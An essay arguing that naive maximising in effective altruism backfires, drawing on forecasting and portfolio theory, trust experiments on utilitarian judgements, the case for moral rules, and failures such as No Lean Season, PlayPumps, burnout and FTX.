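They tested the whole range between regression and tallying on the same 20 problems. The best version was always between the two, however much data they used. Ordinary regression beat tallying in these tests because it no longer had to estimate which way each cue pointed, which removed a source of error. More data can also remove a simple rule's advantage. In predicting house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 past cases but lost to it with 100.

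Portfolio choices similarly range from relying fully on the estimates to splitting money equally across assets. Robust optimisation chooses the portfolio that does best in the worst case, assuming that the estimates may be wrong by up to some amount. As that amount grows without limit, the chosen portfolio approaches the equal split, according to a 2012 proof cited in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*. The best amount of caution is often moderate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives an example with 40 assets and 100 observations in which a moderately cautious portfolio performs better than one that relies fully on the data. The paper's formula for correcting over-optimistic past results also identified the right amount of caution from those observations.

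The objection is sound in theory. The foundation's blended forecast beat both of its simpler ones, and no rule that ignores useful information can beat a method that weights it properly. In practice, though, someone has to choose the weight, and with 20 past cases it is hard to tell which intermediate version will predict best. Someone who tries many versions on those cases can also overfit the choice of method.

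But she doesn't need to be very accurate. In the foundation's case, giving a programme's own average some weight, up to about two thirds, works better than ignoring it, and giving it less than full weight works better than relying on it completely. A simple rule is better mainly when someone would otherwise use the raw estimates, or has no idea how far to trust them.

Whether this counts as optimising better or optimising less depends on the standard. A forecaster who raises θ optimises less if the standard is fit to past data, because she deliberately accepts a worse fit. But she does this to predict new cases better, which was always her goal.

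### Dividing a charitable budget

The analogy with investment assumes several things that may not be true of charities, so a foundation with little evidence behind its cost-effectiveness figures would not necessarily be right to divide its money equally.

Most investors dislike risk, so they would spread their money even if they knew every average return. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation has no such reason to spread hers, and if each extra pound did as much good as the last, she would give everything to the programme with the highest properly discounted estimate. Investors also compete for apparent bargains, which tends to stop any one asset from being vastly better than the rest. Charities face no comparable pressure, and in Ord's data on health programmes, the best was dozens of times as effective as the median. The gain from finding the best programme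 may therefore be large enough to justify calculation even with poor data.

An equal split also depends on a sensible list of options. Collins asks whether an investor choosing among two bonds and three shares should split her money two ways or five. A foundation that lists three malaria charities and one research institute would give 75 per cent of its money to malaria, but only 50 per cent if it listed "malaria" and "research". It would also waste a share of its money on each useless programme it listed.

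Equal splitting is easier to justify when programmes have diminishing returns, because giving everything to one programme then wastes some of the money. Suppose a programme's results are proportional to the square root of its funding, so that four times the money does twice the good. The foundation knows that programme A's effectiveness is 1. An early study puts programme B's at 10, but if the study is wrong, B is no better than A. The best division gives each programme a share proportional to the square of its expected effectiveness.

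| Chance that the study is right | Equal split | Trusting the study fully | Discounting the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.05 | 1.99 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 5.57 | 5.59 |

The figures are the expected total good. Trusting the study fully means giving B 99 per cent of the budget. If the study has a 10 per cent chance of being right, this does slightly worse than an equal split, but discounting the study and giving B 78 per cent does better than either. If the study has an even chance of being right, an equal split gives up nearly a fifth of the good the foundation could expect to do. An equal split therefore does better only when the alternative is to trust very weak evidence completely.

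Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, study how to use experimental data on social programmes to decide who should get which treatment. The plan most likely to show a statistically significant improvement makes only small changes to the existing policy. Larger changes can promise larger benefits, but it is less certain that they would be an improvement at all. In the same way, a foundation could start from last year's budget and move money only where the evidence is fairly strong. This would protect it from chasing lucky results, but a badly wrong budget would take longer to correct.

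## How maximising damages trust and one's own judgement

People react to the way someone chooses between them, unlike the programmes on a foundation's list. Someone who tries hard to get a particular response from others may get a worse one because they notice her trying. Her own judgement may suffer too, since she often has something to gain from the answer she calculates.

### Why steering people backfires

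Cotton-Barratt, who invented the story of Bob, sums up the social problem in the slogan that optimisers make bad friends. He means people who enter a conversation wondering how to get someone to say yes or how to seem impressive. He thinks others, especially clever people, are often good at sensing this from very little evidence, and are often right to treat the optimiser as an adversary.

Maximising damages trust partly because people who want a particular outcome tend to share only the information that favours it. Suppose two students each take 12 subjects. You happen to learn that one got a B+ in chemistry, and the other boasts to you about an A- in history. The first may well be the stronger student, because the second probably chose his best grade to boast about. If a student's grades vary around his average with a standard deviation of one grade step, the best of 12 will typically be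 about 1.6 steps above that average, so an A- chosen this way suggests an average between B and B+. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the speaker selects the information and the listener has to correct for it.

The other reason is that manipulation may still benefit the manipulator even if listeners discount what they hear, because he knows better than they do how much to reveal. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks listeners should add a penalty, probably a modest one, and increase it to account for manipulation they don't notice. If a manipulator gains 1 unit whenever he succeeds and people catch him one time in four, he must lose more than 3 units each time they catch him for manipulation to leave him worse off on average.

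Cotton-Barratt exempts some kinds of social optimising, such as looking for the clearest explanation or the best way to help a person feel comfortable. The exemption depends on whether the other person would willingly collaborate in the aim. A fundraiser helps donors decide when she works hard to make her charity's accounts easy to follow, but not when she works equally hard to find out which photographs stop them asking questions.

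One of his readers, who had studied lobbying in Washington, replied that powerful people tolerate many attempts to influence them. Lobbyists bring officials biased research, and the officials use it to make decisions that fit their own values. This is plausible where officials know what each lobbyist wants and can hear from the other side. It is less reassuring for someone who hides her aims from a friend, because the friend doesn't know what she wants.

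### Too many conflicts

Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has worked on the norms of effective altruism, thinks that people who apply its ideas naively also get into too many conflicts. When an organisation makes a decision that seems to reduce its impact, they think only about that loss. They forget that a conflict can exhaust both sides, make them less willing to work together later and harm the culture around them. They also expect others to take criticism better than people usually do. Most people feel that their projects are their own, and react badly when a critic seems to intrude. Overconfident critics may also see an obvious mistake where there is only reasonable disagreement.

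These errors compound. Suppose a decision will do 100 units of good if it goes the right way and 100 units of harm if it goes the wrong way, compared with leaving the matter alone. A critic who is 90 per cent sure she is right, and thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting her way, values objecting at 0.5 × (90 − 10) = 40 units. If critics like her are right only 60 per cent of the time and get their way 20 per cent of the time, objecting is really worth 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4 units. If the quarrel itself does 10 units of harm, objecting then does more harm than good on average. Schubert still thinks some conflicts are worth having, but finds it hard to say which.

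A person's conduct also affects others who share her goals. In the interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Schubert argues that people trying to improve the world should have very high standards of integrity, because their minor lapses can harm thousands of others. If a misleading appeal raises an extra £1,000 for one charity but makes donors slightly warier of 5,000 other fundraisers, costing each of them 50p, the cause as a whole loses £1,500, even though the first charity's accounts show only the gain.

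### A dishonest minority

Karnofsky considers what would happen if effective altruists followed their central idea without moderation. Many of them think people should maximise something like total wellbeing, but they disagree about whether this goal supports telling the truth when a lie would raise more money, or keeping a promise when breaking it would free someone for more useful work. If 20 per cent of effective altruists decided that it didn't support honesty, Karnofsky thinks the community would have noticeably low integrity. A random team of five would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one person willing to deceive the others.

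The honest majority might then change too, because integrity works better where it is common. For example, if being open with a colleague gains 1 point when she is honest and loses 3 when she isn't, openness gains 0.2 points on average when 20 per cent of colleagues are dishonest, but loses 0.2 when 30 per cent are. A small rise in deception could therefore make it sensible for everyone to be guarded, even people who are sure honesty is right.

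Karnofsky doesn't think this has happened. Effective altruists seem to him to have unusually high integrity, though more despite utilitarianism than because of it, he thinks. He credits their moderation and their ordinary mixture of values, and worries about circles where people show off how little moderation they accept. His 80 and 20 per cent figures are imaginary, so he is warning about what could happen without giving evidence that it does.

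### Do people distrust those who would harm a few to save many?

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested how a person's moral judgments affect whether others trust them. It used a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned that another person either approved of pushing him, because it is better to save five lives than one, or rejected it, because killing people is just wrong. They then played a trust game with that person. The participant chose how much of a small sum to send, the experimenters multiplied it, and the other person decided how much to send back. Sending a lot made sense only if the participant expected a fair return.

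When 144 people played a trust game for real money, they sent 59 per cent of it to a partner who rejected killing one person to save others and 40 per cent to one who approved. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains that you can't fully trust someone who judges actions by their consequences, because they might decide to break a rule in their dealings with you.

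The effect depended on the dilemma, however:

| Dilemma | Share sent to someone who rejects the killing | Share sent to someone who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 59% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley towards one worker | 53% | 59% |
| Killing a trapped soldier to spare him torture | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the diverted trolley case was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues think people distrust someone who would use another person merely as a means. The man on the footbridge dies because his body stops the trolley, whereas the worker on the other track dies as a side effect. The soldier begs his commander not to leave him to the enemy. So people don't distrust everyone who is willing to weigh up lives.

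When the person who approved of pushing the man said that the decision had been very difficult, participants judged her less harshly, but they didn't send her significantly more money.

FORRT's replication record for *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one successful replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But a later experiment, reported in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), found that participants mostly trusted whoever agreed with them. It analysed 930 people's answers to versions of a dilemma in which gas is leaking into a room of patients in a military hospital, and a doctor can save them by letting it flow into a room with a single soldier. Out of ten credits, participants who favoured sacrificing the soldier gave about 2.7 more to a partner who agreed with them than to one who disagreed,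 and those who opposed it gave about 1.5 more. Since most participants favoured the sacrifice, participants overall trusted its supporters more.

Everett and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it, because participants who would have pushed the man themselves did not generally prefer a partner who agreed with them. In a pilot study by Bostyn and colleagues, such participants did prefer a partner who agreed, so it is unclear how much of the distrust comes from disagreement and how much from the willingness to use people. Either way, if most of the people an altruist works with think an act is wrong, approving of it will probably reduce their trust in her.

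People may be mistaken to distrust a maximiser. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, found that participants sent 69.2 per cent of their money when their partner rejected dropping a man through a trapdoor, and 57.7 per cent when their partner approved. (The paper's regression puts the gap at 21 percentage points, which doesn't match these figures.) But when deciding how much to return, people who rejected the killing gave back 33.2 per cent and people who approved gave back 34.4 per cent. Only 72 people made this decision, with 60 cents at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how either group would behave when faced with a large temptation.

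### Do people distrust impartial altruists?

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) distinguishes two demands of utilitarianism. "Impartial beneficence" means counting everyone's wellbeing equally, while "instrumental harm" means being willing to harm some people for the greater good. Altruists are more likely to face the first, since few ever have to decide whether to kill anyone.

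*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* tested how 23,929 people in 22 countries judged leaders' responses to dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed instrumental harm (harming some people to help more), and more if they endorsed impartial beneficence (giving everyone's welfare equal weight). But in three experiments with 1,378 people, *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* found that participants cooperated less with an impartial person than with a partial one, because she seemed less warm. The person's role probably matters. Capraro and colleagues mention a finding that people prefer a friend or spouse who helps a family member over one who volunteers for a cause, but prefer the reverse in a political leader.

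The research closest to altruistic planning concerns donors. *Does Maximizing Good Make People Look Bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies comparing donors who deliberate about cost-effectiveness with donors who empathise with the recipients. People saw the deliberators as less moral and less desirable as social partners. People also accurately anticipated this reaction, which may help explain why many donors give less effectively than they could.

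Seeming a little cold is a drawback of optimising, but it doesn't show that these donors optimise too much. If comparing charities lets someone save ten times as many lives, the drawback is small by comparison. It matters more for an organiser or fundraiser, whose results depend on whether people like and trust her.

### Trading with people who have other goals

Trust also allows people with different goals to help each other. Ord calls this moral trade, and described some examples to 80,000 Hours. In one, a person who cares most about global poverty, and could easily give up meat, agrees to become a vegetarian if a friend who cares most about factory farming donates to a poverty charity. Each thinks the world is better for it. In another, two people who plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun rights instead give the $2,000 to a charity they both value.

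Someone who insists on the last few per cent of her own goal can miss larger gains from cooperation. Suppose two colleagues pursue different goals, and one controls a budget while the other controls a team's time. A goal that gets a share *x* of either resource gains 2*x* − *x*² from it. If both colleagues keep everything for themselves, each goal gains 1.00. If each gives the other a tenth, each goal loses 0.01 and gains 0.19, for a total of 1.18. Either colleague could gain another 0.01 by taking the other's tenth and keeping her own, but a colleague who expects that will refuse to deal with her.

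Ord acknowledges that moral trade is hard to arrange. A receipt can prove that someone donated, but not that they wouldn't have donated anyway. Paying people to stop doing something you think is bad may also encourage others to claim they were about to do it. Such deals are therefore easier between friends than strangers, which gives a committed altruist another reason not to treat her friends as targets.

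### When the calculator has something to gain

Someone might hope to avoid these social costs by keeping her calculations to herself. But then nobody else can check them, and her own interests may be affecting the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, made the best-known version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). It runs roughly as follows:

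1. Evolution has sometimes shaped people to believe that they are acting for the good of others when their actions mainly benefit themselves.
2. Seizing power may be an example. Revolutionaries start out believing they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and power then corrupts them as well, though they never planned this.
3. If so, the fact that it seems good for everyone that you should take power is weak evidence that it would be.
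4. You can't detect the bias just by looking inward, because biased judgements feel like plain facts about the world.
5. You should therefore follow a rule against the act itself, even when breaking the rule would benefit everyone.

Yudkowsky says it may be wiser not to weaken the last step to "even when breaking the rule *seems* to benefit everyone", because people would reply that in their case it really does.

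In a hypothetical example, breaking a serious rule would do good in one tempting case out of a hundred and harm in the rest. An impartial judge recognises 90 per cent of the good cases and wrongly approves of 1 per cent of the others, so when she approves of breaking the rule, she is right 48 per cent of the time. Someone with an interest in the answer also recognises 90 per cent of the good cases, but wrongly approves of 30 per cent of the others, so her approval is right only 3 per cent of the time. Acting on her judgement makes sense only if breaking the rule does at least 33 times as much good in a good case as it does harm in a bad one.

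A self-interested person's errors favour what she wants from the start, unlike the errors behind the optimiser's curse, and searching further can make them worse. Someone who wants to break a promise can keep looking for a justification. If she considers ten bad arguments, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of convincing her, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary story for the bias and little direct evidence, but the argument depends only on the more modest claim that people tend to favour conclusions that suit them. Mistakes of this kind matter more for people who can achieve a lot. Ord compares a person's virtue to a multiplier on her impact, usually between −1 and +1. Character varies far less than the effectiveness of charities, but a negative multiplier turns a large impact into a large harm.

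Philosophers often describe cases in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky considers replying that biased humans could never be certain of this, but admits that the reply is a dodge. Every legal system, for example, has to accept some risk of jailing innocent people in order to jail the guilty, even if nobody writes down how much. He thinks rules against such killing are justified because the consequences are better when biased people follow them, not because the rules are right in themselves. He also thinks a well-designed AI without the bias would not need them. One reader replied that corrupted humans would program that AI.

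The argument can also apply to people who sacrifice too much. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate the harm their own comforts do to others. They would need a rule to look after themselves even when this seemed wrong, or they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up others' oxygen. An anxious altruist who feels guilty about every cup of coffee may be a little like this. If so, she should distrust her conclusion that she should give up sleep and holidays, just as an ambitious person should distrust the conclusion that he should be in charge.

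### The older case for rules

Utilitarians have long defended rules. In *Utilitarianism*, published in the 1860s, John Stuart Mill answered the objection that nobody has time to work out the effects of an action before taking it. He replied that people have had all of human history to learn what lying and killing tend to lead to, just as sailors go to sea with an almanac that has already been calculated. On this view, a rule against lying summarises far more experience than one person could collect.

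R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, described two levels of moral thinking. An imaginary "archangel", with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, could work out the best act every time. Ordinary people lack the time and information for this and easily deceive themselves in their own favour, so in daily life they should rely on firm principles. They should reason about consequences mainly when choosing those principles or when two of them conflict. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Hare had already made many of the same points.

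Ord argues that uncertainty about which moral theory is right is a reason not to maximise, even for someone without bias. A utilitarian calculation might favour killing a million people to save a million and one. Doing so would gain a single life if utilitarianism is right, but would be a terrible crime if it is wrong.

It is unclear how firmly a consequentialist can hold a rule she accepts only because it is useful. One of Karnofsky's readers recalled that the philosopher Derek Parfit had worried about this. Someone who keeps promises for utilitarian reasons still believes in utilitarianism, and may return to utilitarian reasoning when a promise becomes inconvenient. Parfit considered whether people might have to make themselves forget that they had ever believed the theory. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had gone further, suggesting that an act could be right if done in secret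 and wrong if done openly. Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism" because it divides people into an informed elite and everyone else.

Sidgwick's suggestion fits badly with the case for rules, because it gives self-serving people the exemption they want. Another reader suggested, more practically, that since most utilitarians are, or should be, unsure of their theory, they can live by a morality that utilitarianism recommends and that they also find plausible independently. They then have a second reason to keep a promise when the utilitarian reason seems to fail.

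### Rules that protected injustice

Rules have also protected terrible practices. Laws and customs once allowed slavery, denied women basic rights and punished homosexuality, and many people who followed them thought they were behaving decently. Ord points out that theories which clash with common sense have more "reformative power", because they are less likely to contain the prejudices of their time. Mill used utilitarian arguments to defend women's legal rights, and Jeremy Bentham used them in the eighteenth century to call for animal protection, better treatment of prisoners and an end to laws against homosexuality. But Ord calls this power a double-edged sword, because when a theory contradicts common sense, sometimes the theory is wrong.

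Moral reform doesn't usually require people to act alone on a private calculation. Mill and Bentham wanted to change the law for everyone, not to exempt themselves from it. When someone argues for a new rule, other people can look for mistakes before anyone acts on it. Parfit, too, wanted a few people to keep believing in consequentialism so they could speak up if the morality everyone else followed became disastrous.

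Sometimes reform is too slow, and obeying an unjust rule means taking part in a serious wrong. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support every rule equally. Slaveholders obviously benefited from the laws that protected slavery, so their belief that those laws were good for everyone deserved as little trust as a revolutionary's belief that he should rule. Someone who hid a fugitive slave broke the law at her own risk and for another person's benefit, so we have little reason to suspect her of self-serving reasoning. We have much more reason to suspect a fundraiser who concludes that she may mislead her donors for the greater good.

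## Cases from altruistic planning

We can't rerun an ambitious altruistic project less ambitiously to see whether it would have done more good. The best substitute is to ask what a sensible person with the same aims and information would probably have done. The four cases here are all failures that attracted attention, so we can't use them to judge how often ambitious projects fail.

### A bus fare to escape the hungry season

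In northern Bangladesh, farm labourers struggle to find work in the months before the main rice harvest, and many of their families go hungry. They could earn more in a city, but a family with almost nothing may not dare to buy a bus ticket when there might be no job there. A programme called No Lean Season offered to cover the fare. Evidence Action (2016), the charity that ran it, estimated that such seasons affect 300 million poor rural people worldwide.

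The early evidence was unusually good. In 2008 the economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered randomly chosen households $8.50 if they sent someone away to work. The offer persuaded an extra 22 per cent of households to send a migrant, and the migrants' families at home consumed more. Three years later, without further payment, households that had received the offer were still more likely to send a migrant. The Global Innovation Fund, which helped to pay for later research, described the gains in the trials between 2008 and 2014 as "very large and persistent". GiveWell thought there was strong evidence that the subsidies raised household income, and made the programme one of its top charities.

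In 2017 Evidence Action and a Bangladeshi organisation, RDRS, expanded the programme to almost 700 villages and lent money to over 40,000 labourers. Fewer people than expected took the loans. According to the IGC, an economic research centre, the programme did not increase migration, so income and consumption did not rise. GiveWell took the programme off its list of top charities. Evidence Action then broke with its local partner after allegations of financial impropriety, and in June 2019 it announced it was closing the programme. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives both the trial results and the break as reasons.

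The programme could work only if the money made people migrate and migrating made them better off. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* finds mixed evidence that the money increased migration, but moderately strong evidence that migrating made people better off in trials where migration rose. If the payment persuades few extra households to send a migrant, the charity spends far more for each one. Suppose 36 households in 100 would send a migrant anyway, and a payment of $8.50 to each household that does so raises this to 58, roughly as in the 2008 trial. The charity then spends about $22 for each extra household. If the payment raises the number only to 38, each extra household costs about $160.

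In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mobarak and several colleagues later blamed the way the programme delegated decisions. In their account, loan officers tended to lend to people who would have migrated anyway. If so, this resembles Goodhart's law, because a loan to a confident regular migrant looks like a success in the records but doesn't affect whether that person migrates.

The optimiser's curse would also lead us to expect some disappointment, since GiveWell picked the programme out of many for its impressive results. But with only one programme, nobody can tell how much of the disappointment came from luck in the early results and how much from the expansion.

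A moderate donor who stuck to malaria nets would probably have done more good in 2017 than one who funded No Lean Season. That doesn't make the programme a clear case of over-optimisation, because the expansion was partly a test of whether it worked. AEA RCT Registry's *No Lean Season 2017-2019 Evaluation* lists among its aims finding out whether the earlier benefits would survive at scale. Lending to millions of people on the strength of the early trials alone would have been the error. When the benefits didn't survive, Evidence Action published the result and eventually ended the programme. GiveWell praised the charity's "unusually strong self-analysis and transparency". Evidence Action still considers it unclear whether migration subsidies are cost-effective.

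### The roundabout that pumped water

A PlayPump was a children's roundabout connected to a water pump. As children played, it would pump water into a raised tank, and companies would pay for repairs by advertising on the tank's sides. The idea won a World Bank award in 2000. In 2006 the American government and several private foundations announced $16.4 million of support, and the organisers planned to install 4,000 pumps by 2010 to supply up to 10 million people.

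Each pump cost about $14,000, roughly four times as much as an ordinary hand pump. In 2009 the journalist Andrew Chambers calculated in the *Guardian* that the pumps could not supply as many people as planned. To give 2,500 people 15 litres a day, each pump had to supply 37,500 litres. At the makers' figure of 1,400 litres an hour, children would have had to play for almost 27 hours a day. In practice women often had to push the roundabout, which many found tiring and undignified. Many pumps also broke down and stayed broken for months. In 2010 the Case Foundation, one of the main backers, publicly acknowledged that the programme had fallen short.

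People who wanted to supply as much clean water as possible would have compared the roundabout with a hand pump, tested both in a few villages and asked the women who collected the water. The backers' main mistake seems to have been doing too little of this checking before they committed to thousands of pumps. A moderate optimiser who bought the usual hand pump would have done better, but so would someone who searched much harder.

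There is no good evidence that the promoters refined the design for donors at the villagers' expense, although one could argue that they did. A roundabout full of laughing children makes a better fundraising image than an ordinary hand pump, and if the promoters judged the design by its appeal to donors, they were using a proxy that had little to do with litres of water. It is just as likely that they sincerely loved the idea and didn't check it. The backers needed to calculate more, so the case is a useful warning against treating every failed charity as a reason to aim less hard.

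### Giving up rest and friends

Some people try to maximise their impact by cutting out everything in their lives that doesn't contribute to it. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), Tyler Alterman, a former effective altruist organiser, describes how he organised his whole life around a duty to do good, and burned out. He later came to value other parts of life for their own sake. Julia Wise, another early effective altruist, has written about crying over a toffee apple because the money could have gone to charity. She and her husband found it easier to decide once a year how much to give, and then stop weighing up each purchase.

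The person in these accounts tries to maximise the hours or money that go to good causes, but her goal leaves out her health and willingness to continue, which she needs to do any good later. This closely fits the earlier model of an incomplete goal, because she can always give up a little more sleep or friendship to work more. Fixed attention may make the problem worse, since a person who counts her working hours has no similar count of how tired she is.

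Research on working hours makes the story plausible. The economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that people who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than people who worked 56. Research and management are very different from filling shells, and nobody knows at what point extra hours stop adding much in those jobs.

Even if long hours raise output, the gain may be smaller than the loss from burnout. Suppose someone gets 10 per cent more done each year by working to exhaustion, but burns out after three years and loses the fourth. She achieves 3.3 years' worth of ordinary work, while a colleague with normal hours achieves 4. She would have needed to get a third more done each year to break even. If only one such person in ten burned out, however, the group would average 4.29 years' worth, more than the colleague. The argument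 against long hours therefore depends on how common burnout is and how much of it the extra effort causes.

The evidence that perfectionism harms people who do altruistic work is poor. Amy Joscelyne and colleagues published an internet survey of 346 human rights workers in 2015. About 19 per cent met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder and 15 per cent for depression, and perfectionists tended to have more symptoms of both. But people with symptoms may have been more likely to respond, there was no comparison group, and many respondents had witnessed or suffered violence. The survey also measured perfectionism and symptoms at the same time, so it couldn't show which came first.

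First-person accounts have different weaknesses. People who burn out have more reason to write about their limits than people who work 70 hours a week and enjoy it. The writers also can't know whether they would have become ill anyway. A moderate person with the same aims would quite plausibly have achieved more over a whole career than some of these writers, but we can't tell from these accounts how often this happens.

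### FTX and the customers' money

Sam Bankman-Fried said he was earning to give, which means making as much money as possible to donate it. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By 2022, customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day on FTX, and a fund linked to it was making large grants to projects that effective altruists favoured.

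*United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (FindLaw), the appeal court's opinion of June 2026, describes how FTX lost customer deposits it had promised to keep safe. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had secretly programmed the exchange to let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts, with a credit line of $65 billion. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's net assets dropped from more than $40 billion to around $10 billion, and lenders asked for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send a lender a false balance sheet. Other customer money went on investments, political donations, property and a lavish lifestyle.

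On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried stole $8 billion from customers.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in 2023, and in 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. In April 2026 Kaplan rejected his request for a new trial, which he had written without a lawyer (Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). The appeal court upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June. He applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September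 he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction (Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*), which still stood as of late 2026.

His main defence was that his investments were sound, that some later became very profitable, and that customers would have got their money back in time. The appeal court accepted that many victims may be fully compensated, but ruled that this was irrelevant because FTX defrauded its customers as soon as it moved their money. Later profits also do little to justify his gamble by the standard of expected value, and the customers had never agreed to it.

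### Betting a fortune on a coin

Bankman-Fried often described himself as close to risk-neutral about money, meaning that he cared about the average return and hardly at all about how much it might vary. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 51 per cent chance of $2 million, because the second million improves their lives less than the first. He argued that this doesn't apply to a donor, who can always find more people to help. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep taking the same bet. With some caveats, he said he would.

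The table shows what happens to a donor who keeps staking everything on such a bet. The last column assumes that the good she does is proportional to the square root of the money she gives. Both the money and the good start at 1.

| Bets taken | Chance of having any money left | Average money | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.22 | 0.04 |

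Her average wealth rises with every bet, but only because of a tiny chance that she becomes enormously rich. The average amount of good she does falls, because she can't use the thousandth fortune nearly as well as the first. It is therefore a mistake to treat money as if it were the good it buys, and someone who cares equally about every life can still have good reason to be cautious with money.

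Bankman-Fried could reply that a square-root model of returns is too pessimistic. Ord pointed out to 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried cared about factory farming, a problem large enough to spend vast sums on. But even if returns diminish so slowly that doubling the money does 87 per cent more good, a donor should want at least a 53.6 per cent chance of winning before she stakes everything on a double-or-nothing bet.

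His reasoning works much better for small donors. Suppose other people already give 100 to a cause, and the good done is proportional to the square root of the total. Someone who plans to give 1 needs a 50.1 per cent chance of winning to justify betting her gift at double or nothing, because her gift hardly changes the total, while someone who plans to give 200 needs a 59 per cent chance. Bankman-Fried had become a very large donor in some small fields, so he was one of the few people for whom this difference mattered. After FTX collapsed, the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45 per cent of recent grants aimed at the long-term future would not meet its new, higher standard. This suggests that the last grants made while money was plentiful were worth less than the earlier ones.

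All this assumes that the worst outcome is zero. Bankman-Fried was betting with other people's deposits, so he could leave the world worse off than if he had never started. If winning such a bet does 1 unit of good and losing it does 3 units of harm to depositors and to the causes he supported, he needs a better than 75 per cent chance of winning for the bet to do more good than harm on average, even without diminishing returns.

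### Why did he do it?

There is fairly good evidence that Bankman-Fried took risk-neutral and utilitarian ideas seriously. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in utilitarianism. She added that working for him had made her more willing to lie and steal. Ord notes that Bankman-Fried's parents had brought him up on utilitarianism before he heard of effective altruism. He might have followed similar ideas without the movement, though Ord thinks it gave him a receptive audience and a good reputation to exploit.

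But people can hold a theory without acting on it. Shortly after the collapse, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at *Vox*, asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He replied that a lot of it was, though he later said he had meant only certain kinds of corporate virtue. His political donations could have served a cause or bought influence, and his spending on expensive property is hard to explain as altruism.

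Bankman-Fried's personality may explain much of his conduct. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism and advised Bankman-Fried's foundation, recalls a dispute at Alameda in early 2018. The firm had started to lose money, and several colleagues tried to buy Bankman-Fried out and then left. They described him to MacAskill as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. He may have been drawn to risk-neutral arguments because he already had an appetite for risk, rather than acquiring the appetite from the arguments. Pride could also have made it hard for him to admit, once Alameda was in trouble, that his success had been partly an illusion.

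Bankman-Fried blamed error. He told the jury that his biggest mistake was not having a dedicated risk team, and that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion. One of MacAskill's readers also thought that customers' money had ended up in the wrong place through poor record-keeping. Poor records may well explain why the shortfall grew so large, but they don't explain a false balance sheet or secret privileges in the code, and the jury didn't believe Bankman-Fried's account.

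Some of his bets were probably bad even in expectation. He testified that he had felt safe because Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion. Much of this surplus was in cryptocurrencies connected with FTX, whose price depended on people trusting FTX. When customers panicked, the surplus fell to just above zero within days. A careful risk-neutral trader would also have noticed that the surplus could vanish just when it was needed, so risk neutrality doesn't fully explain his mistake.

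Another of MacAskill's readers argued that effective altruism must bear some responsibility, because its members had committed more than 10 per cent of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. One fraud can't establish that rate, because the same fraud prompted the calculation. The reader's stronger point was that FTX employed many people who shared its founder's vision.

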